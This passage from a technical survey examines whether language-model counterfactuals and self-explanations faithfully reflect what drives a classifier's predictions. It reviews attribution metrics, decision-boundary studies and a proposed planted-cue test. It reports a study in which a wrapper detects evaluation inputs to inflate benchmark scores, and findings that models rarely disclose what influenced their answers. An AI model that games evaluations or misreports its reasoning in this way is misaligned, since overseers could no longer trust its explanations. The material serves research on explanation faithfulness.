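The rationale-guided prompt had a lower flip rate than the baseline in only nine of the 20 combinations, though it did worse than chat history in 13. The losses against the baseline were mostly in the three largest Qwen models. On film reviews, their flip rates were 7 to 11 points lower than with the baseline prompt, while those of LLaMA 8B and 70B were 14 and 7 points higher. The flip rates are consistent with a test set of 199 reviews, for which the difference between two rates near 85% has a standard error of up to about 3.6 points. The Qwen losses on reviews are therefore probably real, but they don't generalize to all language models.

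Dehghanighobadi and colleagues provide better support. They tested seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets, using two prompts. One asked the model for a counterfactual with a given target label. The other told it to first identify the parts of the text behind its prediction and then change only those. Identifying those parts first lowered the share of rewrites that reached the target in 30 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset, and raised it in 11. On SST2, Gemma-2-27B's share fell from 99% to 86%. The edits didn't reliably get smaller either. Llama-3.3-70B's average edit distance on sentence pairs rose from 38% to 77% of the text.

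Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to produce more valid counterfactuals, but in their results with the simple prompt, the larger model of each family did better in 12 of 18 comparisons and worse in five.

The rationale may hurt because it restricts the edit to words the model lists as decisive, and that list is only a guess. In one of Kalyvas and colleagues' examples, the original text describes a film as "dull, predictable" and says it failed to engage the audience. Without a rationale, the ending becomes "pleasantly surprising". With one, the model lists "dull", "predictable", "failed" and "engage", and ends with "managed to engage the audience". The second ending keeps more of the original but praises the film less. Higher ESMP could come from the same restriction. A model asked for important words will tend to list the ones people would mark, and then edit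 those words whether or not they determined its prediction.

A harder task shows more clearly how poorly a model may predict its own answers. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues asked models to revise arithmetic word problems so that the models' own answers would change to a given number. In one problem, someone puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds another 2 pounds and then doubles the total, which makes 16. To change the answer to 25, Llama-3.1-70B raised the first weight to 3 pounds. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, and the model answered 26. Starting with 3.5 pounds would have made the correct answer 25. With the simple prompt, no model reached its target in more than 13% of these problems.

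Mistral-Small's success rate on the revised problems rose from 0% to 86% when the earlier conversation stayed in the prompt. That conversation contains the target number, so the model may have repeated the number instead of solving the revised problem.

### Overshooting the boundary or stopping short

A flipped prediction shows only that the rewrite crossed the model's decision boundary, and in free text nobody can work out the smallest edit that would have done so. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* avoids this problem by using small tables. Each row describes a person by age and education, a house by its size and number of rooms and floors, or a patient by four medical and personal details, and a template turns the row into a sentence. Each dataset has 1,600 to 1,936 rows, covering every combination of the allowed values, so the researchers could map a model's entire decision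 boundary by having it classify every row.

They then compared the model's counterfactual $z'_i$ with the nearest row that the model really labels differently, $z_{i,M}$. The excess distance is

$$ED_i = d(z_i, z'_i) - d(z_i, z_{i,M})$$

Here $d$ is the average difference across the features, with each difference divided by that feature's range. Suppose a model labels a house with two bedrooms, two bathrooms, one floor and 2,500 square feet as cheap, and one more bedroom would be enough to change the label to expensive. Bedrooms range from one to five, so adding one is a difference of 0.25, and averaging over the four features gives a distance of about 0.06. If the model instead proposes the largest house in the dataset, the distance is 0.80 and the excess distance is 0.74.

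Models often made this kind of proposal. When the prompt didn't ask for a small edit, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, flipped its own prediction every time, but its average excess distance was 0.16 for incomes, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. When it had to make a house expensive, it proposed the largest house available in 46% of cases.

Asking for the smallest possible edit caused the opposite problem. Only about 40% of o3's edits changed its answer, though those that did had an excess distance of at most 0.02. Across all seven models and three datasets, 2.89% of counterfactuals exactly matched a nearest row with the open request, and 14.9% did with the strict one. A clinician who relied on a failed edit would wrongly believe that, say, a slightly lower blood pressure would have changed the model's answer.

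Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this, at least for o3, which correctly picked the nearest of four rows in all 1,000 trials. An unstable boundary doesn't explain it either, since 91.4% of Llama-3.3-70B's failed edits still failed under each of 50 different wordings of the income question.

The models don't seem to try to predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning traces from a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 70 billion parameters, the model compared distances well but never considered how it would classify the new row. It often wrote about the boundary of some external model instead. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised the share of successful edits only from 21.44% to 23.34%, and many of the predictions appeared to be wrong. The paper suggests this is because ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would answer in a separate conversation. All seven models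 date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

However, a user can test the model's counterfactuals instead of relying on its self-knowledge. Randl and colleagues (2025) also found in *Mind the Gap* that self-written counterfactuals often fail to change the model's prediction. They solved this by sampling several candidates at a high temperature and running the model on each, which was on average 16 times faster than SHAP. This is much like CGV with one model in every role, and it has the same weakness, since all the candidates may come from general knowledge about sentiment.

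### Using a counterfactual to find the important words

A counterfactual could also help a model name its important words, instead of the other way round. Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, compared three ways of getting a model's top $k$ words:

- **Direct:** the model classifies the text and lists the words.
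- **Parallel:** the model writes a counterfactual and, if its own label changes, lists the words after comparing the two texts.
- **Sequential:** the model lists the words first, then writes a counterfactual and may revise its list.

If the counterfactual fails, the last two methods fall back on the direct list.

To score a list, Tan and colleagues replace its words with blanks and have the same model fill them so that the sentiment reverses. The decision-changing rate is the share of the refilled texts $x''_i$ that the model then labels differently:

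$$\text{DCR}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\bigl[f(x''_i) \neq f(x_i)\bigr]$$

If the list for "a slow but brilliant film" contains only "brilliant", the model can fill the blank with "tedious" and probably flip the label. A flip is much harder if the list contains only "slow", because "brilliant" stays in the text. The blanks are meant to restrict the model's edits to the listed words, much as MiCE's masks do, although the model occasionally changed other words too.

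Tan and colleagues tested LLaMA3-70B and GPT-4o on 100 texts each from Amazon reviews, SST2 and IMDB, with $k$ between 1 and 5. The parallel method beat the direct list in 11 of 16 comparisons and tied in the other five. With LLaMA3-70B, the parallel method's average rate was 83.4%, compared with 81.0% for the direct list. With GPT-4o, the averages were 75.0% and 72.6%. The sequential method had a slightly lower average than the parallel one and did worse than the direct list in four of the six Amazon comparisons.

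The gain of 2.4 points, about two reviews in a hundred, is small but consistent. The counterfactual may not be its cause. In the Amazon prompts, only the parallel method told the model to leave out stop words (common words like "the" and "of"), which could improve a list on its own. The model may also fill a blank with a short phrase, so it could reverse the sentiment even when the word it replaces is unimportant. Tan and colleagues didn't test lists of random words, which would have shown how much this matters.

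### Training a model to report what changed its answer

Special training could reward a model for describing its own behaviour, even if ordinary training doesn't. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) trained models to report whether their answers depended on information supplied with a question, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage. In their experiments, a "counterfactual" is the answer the model gives without that information.

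Suppose a user asks a trivia question and suggests an answer, and the model agrees. The researchers rerun the question four times without the suggestion. They count the suggestion as influential if the model gives the suggested answer at most once, and as making no difference if it gives that answer three or four times. They leave out cases with exactly two. They then rewrite only the last line of the model's original response to credit the suggestion or say "none", and fine-tune the model on the result. The method, called CREDIT, needs no human labels.

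Their measure averages the share of influential suggestions that the model credits and the share of other suggestions that it correctly doesn't credit. Eleven untrained frontier models scored between 0.50, which is chance, and 0.66. Nine of them credited only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but it also credited 65% of those that had made no difference.

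CREDIT raised the score from 0.49 to 0.86 for Qwen3-8B, and to between 0.85 and 0.90 for three other open models. A control with shuffled labels stayed at 0.50, so the gain didn't come from learning the format. Qwen3-8B also improved from 0.49 to 0.77 on answers that agreed with the suggestion, where crediting every suggestion that matches the answer doesn't help. That shortcut could otherwise score well, because most of the wrong suggestions that a model accepts are influential.

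When Zhou and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning, the reasoning scored 0.74, but the final answer still scored only 0.50. A model trained only on user suggestions got worse at reporting its use of tool outputs, falling from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four kinds of information helped with most unseen kinds, but hardly at all with notes in the system prompt.

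The same training method might teach a model to name the words that most affect its predictions, but Zhou and colleagues didn't try this. It would be harder, because a question is still complete without the suggestion, while a review with a word missing may no longer make sense. They also don't claim that the trained models introspect. A model could instead learn a general pattern, such as that it tends to follow suggestions on obscure questions.

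### Predicting the model's other answers

A more favorable result comes from a test in which the model doesn't write a counterfactual at all. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answer yes/no questions and explain their answers in ordinary prose. Most of the questions came from tables of real data, such as medical records. A second model then predicted how the first would answer a similar question that differed in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without it. The score, normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

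$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Averaged over five predictor models, the gain was positive for all 18 models, ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%.

This is consistent with the results on decision boundaries, because the new test is much easier to pass. An explanation that mentions a patient's age and chest pain helps a predictor even if it doesn't give the age at which the answer would change. The model would need that age to write a minimal counterfactual. The new test also uses similar cases from real data, whereas a model writing its own counterfactual has to find a suitable case itself.

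The explanations could still mislead. For 6% to 15% of the predictions, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

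Mayne and colleagues also tested whether self-explanations contain anything another model couldn't have written. They replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell in all five model families, from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. Self-explanations therefore seem to contain some information about the model that explanations by other models lack, but it accounts for only about 5% to 12% of the gain, and a different model that had seen only the question and the answer could supply the rest.

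## Measuring whether a rewrite reflects the attribution

A rewrite reflects an attribution only if three conditions are met. The attribution scores must match what the classifier relies on (attribution faithfulness), the generator must change the high-scoring words (adherence), and those changes must alter the classifier's prediction. Papers often conflate these conditions, for example by treating a high flip rate as evidence that the attribution was faithful.

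### How each link can fail on its own

The earlier toy classifier $C$ gives a text the score $0.25 + 0.15r + 0.2m$, where $r$ is 1 if "brilliant" is present, and labels the text positive if the score is above 0.5. This time, let $m$ be 1 if the text contains either "film" or "picture". "A slow but brilliant film" scores 0.6, and "film" is the most important word.

| Listed word | Edit | New score | List matches classifier | Edit follows list | Prediction changes |
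|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "film" | "film" becomes "movie" | 0.40 | yes | yes | yes |
| "brilliant" | "brilliant" becomes "tedious" | 0.45 | **no** | yes | yes |
| "film" | "brilliant" becomes "tedious" | 0.45 | yes | **no** | yes |
| "film" | "film" becomes "picture" | 0.60 | yes | yes | **no** |

The rewrite "a slow but tedious film" appears twice, once when the generator followed a wrong list and once when it ignored a correct one. The new prediction is the same both times, so nobody could distinguish the two cases using only the rewrite and the change in prediction.

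An unchanged prediction is the easiest failure to detect, because it takes only another run of the classifier. Checking the other two links requires the list of important words, and researchers have done it less often:

| Method | Attribution faithfulness | Adherence | Changed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE and the three-step procedure | not tested (the generator names the words) | not tested | tested with the explained model |
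| ZeroCF and FitCF | tested by removing words | not tested | the generator judged its own rewrites |
| CGG and CGV | only indirectly, by replacing saliency with SHAP | modification rate | tested with the explained model |
| iFlip | tested by removing words | examples only | tested with the explained model |
| Self-explanations with ESMP | not tested | overlap with words people marked, not with the model's own list | tested with the model itself |

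### Testing the attribution by removing words

Both of Wang and colleagues' papers, on FitCF and on iFlip, use the same three tests of attribution faithfulness. Let $f_y(x)$ be the classifier's probability for its predicted label $y$, let $e$ be the most important words, and let $x \setminus e$ be the text without them. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f_y(x) - f_y(x \setminus e) \qquad\quad \text{sufficiency} = f_y(x) - f_y(e)$$

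High comprehensiveness is good because removing the important words should weaken the prediction. Those words alone should also support the prediction about as well as the whole text does, so low sufficiency is good.

The other test is a rank correlation. A script removes one word at a time, records how far the probability falls, and compares that ranking of the words with the ranking by attribution score. If the two rankings put $P$ pairs of words in the same order and $Q$ pairs in opposite orders, Kendall's tau for $n$ words is

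$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{n(n-1)/2}$$

It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Suppose a classifier gives "a slow but brilliant film" a probability of 0.90 for "positive". The other numbers are invented too:

| Word | Attribution score | Probability without the word | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| slow | −0.20 | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| but | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
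| brilliant | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| film | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

With only the top word in $e$, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. If "brilliant" alone gets 0.80, sufficiency is 0.10. With the top two words in $e$, suppose "a slow but" gets 0.30 and "brilliant film" gets 0.95. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 and sufficiency is −0.05. Sufficiency is negative because the classifier scores the two words higher than the full sentence, since "slow" is gone. Researchers often average over several lengths of $e$, which here gives a comprehensiveness of 0.575 and a sufficiency of 0.025.

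The five words form ten pairs. The two rankings differ only in the order of "but" and "film", so $\tau$ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The real values in both papers are far lower, at most 0.29. This may be partly because removing a single word from a long text barely changes the prediction, so much of the ranking is noise. Removing one word at a time also misses redundancy. If a review contains both "brilliant" and "superb", deleting either one may have no effect, even though deleting both flips the label.

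### Scoring the edit against the list

Let $W$ be the listed words and $E$ the original words that the generator changed or deleted. Adherence has a recall-type and a precision-type measure:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|W \cap E|}{|W|} \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|W \cap E|}{|E|}$$

CGG's modification rate is a form of recall, while ESMP is a form of precision with human-marked words in place of $W$. If the list for "a slow but brilliant film" contains "brilliant" and "film", the measures are:

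| Rewrite | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| "a slow but tedious film" | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| "a slow but tedious movie" | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "a dull but brilliant film" | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "this boring movie drags on" | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The last rewrite has perfect recall even though it keeps nothing of the original. Kalyvas and colleagues chose precision because a recall-type measure would favour broad edits over minimal ones. But a generator that changes one of 50 listed words and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.02, so it makes sense to report both.

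Both measures also need a baseline. If a generator changes words at random in a text of $n$ words, its expected precision is $|W|/n$ and its expected recall is $|E|/n$. CGG lists 25% of the words, so random editing would give a precision of about 0.25. Dividing precision by $|W|/n$ corrects for this. Random edits and complete rewrites then both score about 1, while "a slow but tedious film" scores 1/0.4 = 2.5.

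Even a high corrected score doesn't show that the generator used the list. It may change "brilliant" in nearly every review whether or not anyone lists it. The list's influence is the difference

$$P(w \in E \mid w \in W) - P(w \in E \mid w \notin W)$$

which a researcher can estimate by prompting the same generator with different lists for the same text. If it changes "brilliant" in 95 of 100 runs with the word listed and in 93 without, the list's effect is two percentage points, although recall for that word is 95%.

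### FitCF's "strong correlation"

Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between the faithfulness of the attribution scores and the quality of FitCF's counterfactuals. If that is right, better attribution should lead to better rewrites, which would be good indirect evidence that the generators use the lists. These are their faithfulness scores, with the value for Llama3-8B first and the value for Qwen2.5-32B second:

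| Attribution method | AG News: comprehensiveness | AG News: sufficiency | AG News: τ | SST2: comprehensiveness | SST2: sufficiency | SST2: τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.13 / 0.12 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.25 / 0.23 | −0.03 / −0.03 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 / 0.32 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.07 / 0.05 | −0.52 / 0.50 | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.22 / 0.21 |
| LIME | 0.61 / 0.53 | −0.02 / −0.01 | 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.29 / 0.29 |
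| SHAP | 0.62 / 0.53 | −0.02 / −0.01 | 0.16 / 0.08 | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.25 / 0.25 |

It's unclear which texts the scores are for. The attributions explain BERT's predictions, so scores on the original texts shouldn't depend on which language model later writes the counterfactual, but the table has different values for the two generators. According to the caption, the scores are for counterfactuals generated by FitCF. If so, they measure how well the attributions explain BERT's label for the finished rewrite, not whether the generator received the right words.

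That reading also has a problem, because the values for Qwen2.5-72B match those for Qwen2.5-32B in 23 of 24 cases, even though the smaller model's AG News edits were about twice as large with three of the four attribution methods. Rewrites that different are unlikely to produce identical scores. Perhaps the two Qwen models shared a sample of original texts and Llama3-8B had a different one.

The −0.52 for Integrated Gradients is almost certainly a misprint. SST2 has two labels, so the predicted label starts with a probability of at least 0.5, and removing words can't raise it by 0.52. The corresponding value for both Qwen models is 0.50. With the minus sign, Integrated Gradients would rank last of four for Llama3-8B instead of third.

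The correlation itself is a Kendall's tau between two rankings of the four attribution methods, one by faithfulness and one by counterfactual quality. On AG News it reaches 1 for sufficiency. Four items have 24 possible orders, so two unrelated rankings agree perfectly 1 time in 24, or about 4%. However, three faithfulness measures and two datasets make six correlations. If those were independent, the chance of at least one perfect agreement would be

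$$1 - \left(\frac{23}{24}\right)^6 \approx 0.23$$

The measures are related, so this is only a rough figure. It would be higher if a perfect correlation in the opposite direction also counted as a finding.

The AG News result is also hard to reproduce from the published numbers because Wang and colleagues don't explain how they combined flip rate, perplexity and edit distance into one quality ranking. Gradient saliency has the highest average flip rate (75.8%) but the worst sufficiency, so ranking by flip rate alone would give a negative correlation. It ranks first only because of the unusual run with Qwen2.5-72B, and without that generator it drops to last. On SST2, where they also report notable correlations, the four average flip rates lie between 94.9% and 95.3%, and ranks don't reflect how small those differences are.

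The paper is also inconsistent about which methods are most faithful. Its analysis names LIME and SHAP, which fits the table, but its conclusion names LIME and Integrated Gradients, the pair it had earlier picked as best for writing counterfactuals. A more convincing analysis would compare the faithfulness of each text's word list with whether the rewrite flipped BERT's label. That would provide hundreds of data points instead of four averages.

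### The follow-up with iFlip

In the iFlip paper, Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with SHAP, LIME, AttnLRP and Gradient × Input. Faithfulness and flip rate were positively correlated on IMDb and AG News. On SNLI the correlation was weaker or even negative, especially when the generator edited the hypothesis. They attribute this to the complexity of entailment and add that attribution is much less faithful on SNLI. These are the average scores over the four attribution methods and three generators:

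| Dataset | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AG News | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| SNLI, premise | 0.06 | −0.18 | 0.18 |
| SNLI, hypothesis | 0.05 | −0.21 | 0.17 |

Only comprehensiveness clearly supports the claim about SNLI. Kendall's tau is higher on SNLI than on the other datasets, perhaps because one word matters more in a short sentence. SNLI has the worst sufficiency if 0 is the best value, as Wang and colleagues treat it, but the best if lower is always better. Its sufficiency values are negative, which means that BERT was more confident when given a few isolated words than when given the complete pair of sentences.

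Even where the correlation is positive, the practical effect is small. On IMDb, AttnLRP's comprehensiveness was between 0.76 and 0.79 and Gradient × Input's was 0.05 or 0.06, but their average flip rates were 99.0% and 98.9%. Rates this close to 100% leave little room for a difference. Flip rates were lower on AG News, where SHAP's average comprehensiveness of 0.60 was over twice that of Gradient × Input, but its flip rate was only 1.4 percentage points higher (79.9% against 78.5%). iFlip's random-word control also suggests that the quality of the list mattered little.

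### Unnatural inputs

The usual objection to removal tests is that they give a classifier fragments unlike the text it learned from. BERT's confidence in isolated SNLI words illustrates this problem. LIME has the same weakness because it also computes its scores from copies of a text with words deleted.

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the deleted words with fluent text. For each of 20 masking patterns, Claude Sonnet 4.5 must fill the gaps and keep the other words unchanged. Half of the copies use neutral replacements meant to preserve the label, and half use replacements meant to push the prediction towards another label. With "brilliant" masked, a neutral copy might be "a slow but superb film", and one meant to change the label might be "a slow but tedious film". The classifier scores all the copies, and a linear model estimates each word's contribution, as in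 ordinary LIME.

The test used 150 texts and BERT classifiers. The main measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a word that people marked as important ranks above one they didn't mark, so random ranking gives 0.5.

| Method | SST-2 (sentiment) | HateXplain (hateful or offensive posts) | CoLA (ungrammatical sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
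| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's poor results to broken text. That explanation seems incomplete, because noise from broken text should push the results towards 0.5, and LIME's are far below it. Reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, both better than LIME-LLM. LIME may have found relevant words but given them the wrong sign, as would happen if its scores were for a different label.

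A larger problem is that ROC-AUC, like ESMP, measures agreement with people, not faithfulness. LIME-LLM may even favour answers that resemble people's, because it prioritises masking words that are predicted to be important, such as sentiment words. Fluent replacements are still useful for testing attribution, provided the masks don't depend on a language model's predictions of which words matter. A tester would also need several replacements per word, because "superb" and "tedious" have very different effects in the same gap.

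### Gaming the removal tests

Unnatural inputs also make the scores easy to manipulate. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) trained a BERT model to recognise whether an input is an original text, a list of important words, or a text with those words missing. They put a wrapper around an ordinary classifier. For an original text, the wrapper returns the classifier's normal output, so predictions and attributions don't change. It returns a probability of 1 for the predicted label when given only the important words, and 0 when given the text without them.

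Suppose the classifier is 70% confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive, and 40% confident after the important words are removed. Comprehensiveness is the difference, 0.3. With the wrapper, the second confidence drops to 0% and comprehensiveness rises to 0.7, though the explanation is the same.

The wrapper raised comprehensiveness on film reviews from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention weights, from 0.26 to 0.83 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.38 to 0.82 for LIME. It also raised the score for randomly chosen words from 0.01 to 0.65, well above any real method's score without the wrapper.

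The demonstration shows that a classifier's behaviour on fragments can change completely while its behaviour on real text stays the same, so comparing attribution methods on one ordinary classifier is safer than comparing scores across classifiers. It doesn't make the FitCF and iFlip scores false, because nobody rigged their BERT models in this way. Some researchers retrain the classifier on texts with missing words so that such inputs resemble its training data, but Hsia and colleagues point out that this explains the retrained classifier instead of the original one.

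### Reasons for one label and routes to another

A faithful list of important words can still lead the generator to change the wrong ones, because the words that support the current label may not be the ones that separate it from the target label. Contrastive attribution addresses this by explaining why a model chose one output over a specific alternative. Yin and Neubig (2022), cited in Giang Nguyen's *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026), found that such explanations differ from ordinary ones and are easier to interpret.

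Suppose BERT labels a news item "business" and the target is "sci/tech". Two words make the following invented contributions to the scores for those labels:

| Word | Business | Sci/tech | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "profits" | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| "bank" | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |

Ordinary attribution ranks "profits" first, but technology news mentions profits too, so replacing that word would move the item only slightly towards "sci/tech". Changing "bank" to "chipmaker" would move it much further. When there are only two labels, the contrast adds no information about their probabilities, because when one falls, the other rises by the same amount.

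ZeroCF can't currently use contrastive scores because its prompt has no target label. The prompts in FitCF, CGG and iFlip include one, so switching them to contrastive scores would be simple. Contrastive scores still wouldn't help when the decisive word is missing from the text, as with the phrase that MiCE had to insert into reading passages.

Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, examine the same gap through necessity and sufficiency. A feature is necessary to the extent that changing it alone can flip the prediction. It is sufficient to the extent that the prediction survives changes to everything else. They measure both by searching for counterfactuals under restrictions. If $V$ is the share of attempts that produce a valid and distinct counterfactual, then

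$$\text{necessity}(j) = V_{\text{only } j \text{ may change}} \qquad\quad \text{sufficiency}(j) = V_{\text{all may change}} - V_{\text{all but } j \text{ may change}}$$

Higher is better for both, so this sufficiency isn't the removal score of the same name.

One of their examples is a classifier that returns 1 if $0.4x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.1x_3 \geq 0.5$, with all three features equal to 1. Setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the sum from 0.6 to 0.2 and flips the output. Setting only $x_2$ to 0 lowers the sum to 0.5, which still meets the threshold. But setting both $x_2$ and $x_3$ to 0 lowers it to 0.4 and flips the output without changing $x_1$, the most important feature. Similarly, a generator can flip a classifier's output without changing the word ranked most important.

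They tested the top features from LIME and SHAP on three tabular datasets of income and credit data. On German-Credit, which has 20 features, changing only one of the top three produced counterfactuals in at most half of the attempts, and often in fewer than 30%. Changing the features outside the top three produced them almost every time. Sufficiency was near zero on two datasets and below 20% on the third, where one feature, the lender's own loan grade, dominated.

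The comparison on German-Credit is lopsided because it sets one feature against 17 that can change together. Necessity also mostly followed the attribution ranking, so the rankings were of some use. But changing all of the top three features together didn't always change the prediction. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes a related property of SHAP, in which each term measures how sufficient a feature is relative to a particular subset of the others. If attribution mostly identifies what supports a prediction, it may be a weak guide to what would change that prediction. These experiments used tabular data, though, and nobody seems to have repeated them on the word lists in counterfactual prompts.

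### Attribution for models that write text

A language model produces its answer token by token, and each new token becomes an input for the next, whereas BERT has one output to explain. Giang Nguyen argues that an attribution score for a language model therefore has no fixed meaning until the user specifies the output, the score being explained, what is held constant, how the model generates its text and which features can receive credit.

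His example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help predict that an adjective like "noir" comes next, so they can get high scores. A user who wants to know which English word led to "noir" can hold the French words fixed and score only the prompt, which gives the answer "black".

In his experiment with Integrated Gradients on 120 trivia questions, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total attribution and the question 25%. When the earlier words were excluded, only about half of the prompt's top five tokens stayed in the top five. Switching between a token's raw score and its probability also reordered the words, with a rank correlation of 0.62 between the two orderings.

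This matters when applying ZeroCF to a classifier that writes its label as text, especially one that reasons first. The prompt should then list words from the text to be edited, with the classifier's reasoning held fixed. Giang Nguyen proposes that the evaluation likewise alter only the features that could receive credit and measure the same score that the attribution explained.

He also found that attributions can be useful even when they fail a mathematical axiom. He tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its internal blocks. Switching between blocks breaks the completeness property of Integrated Gradients, which says that the attributions should add up to the change in output. With 200 steps, they typically missed the true change by 47%. Yet when he removed the top-ranked words first, the rankings still beat random ones for 91% of outputs. Checking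 axioms therefore doesn't replace testing attributions on the model in question.

### A test that covers all three links

A classifier with a planted cue would avoid many of these problems, because the researcher knows in advance which word matters. The cue should be something a language model wouldn't guess, such as "film" in positive reviews and "movie" in negative ones. One possible design is as follows:

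1. Edit a set of training reviews so that "film" or "movie" predicts the label better than the sentiment does, and fine-tune BERT on them. Some reviews need a label that matches the cue but contradicts the sentiment, or BERT could ignore the cue.
2. Fine-tune a second BERT on the same reviews with "film" and "movie" assigned at random.
3. Take new reviews and swap only the cue. Keep those where the swap flips the first classifier's prediction but not the second's.
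4. Compute attribution scores for the first classifier and record whether the cue is among the top words.
5. Prompt the generator once per review under each of four conditions: the attribution list, a random list of the same length, the attribution list with the cue replaced by a random word, and no list.
6. Run the first classifier on every rewrite. If its label changed, restore only the cue and run it again.

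Step 3 uses fluent text to establish what the classifier relies on, so step 4 can test the attribution without deleting words. Step 5 measures adherence, because if rewrites change the cue more often when the list includes it, the increase must come from the list or from chance. Step 6 restores the cue to check that editing it caused the flip. If the original label returns, the other edits weren't enough to change the prediction.

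For the prompt with the attribution list, the share of reviews that flip after the generator follows a correct list is a product:

$$P(\text{cue listed}) \times P(\text{cue changed} \mid \text{listed}) \times P(\text{flip} \mid \text{listed and changed})$$

If the attribution method lists the cue in 90% of reviews, the generator changes it in 40% of those, and 95% of those rewrites flip the label, then all three happen in about 34% of reviews. Most of the loss comes from adherence, so a better attribution method would hardly help. With an ordinary classifier, rewriting the sentiment could flip the label anyway and hide this failure. With this classifier, turning praise into criticism while keeping "film" should usually leave the prediction positive.

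The number of attempts has to be the same for every list, or the effect of extra retries could outweigh the differences between lists. The test also needs more texts than most experiments so far have used. Detecting a rise in the flip rate from 50% to 55% with 80% power takes about 1,560 texts per condition if the samples are independent. This design uses the same reviews in every condition, which should reduce that number.

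A single planted word is an easy case for attribution, while real classifiers often combine many weak cues. A generator that follows the word list in this test might still fail when the evidence is spread over a whole paragraph. The test could be extended with a cue that needs two words together, or with a label that depends on a phrase being absent, since a list of words from the text can't include a missing phrase.
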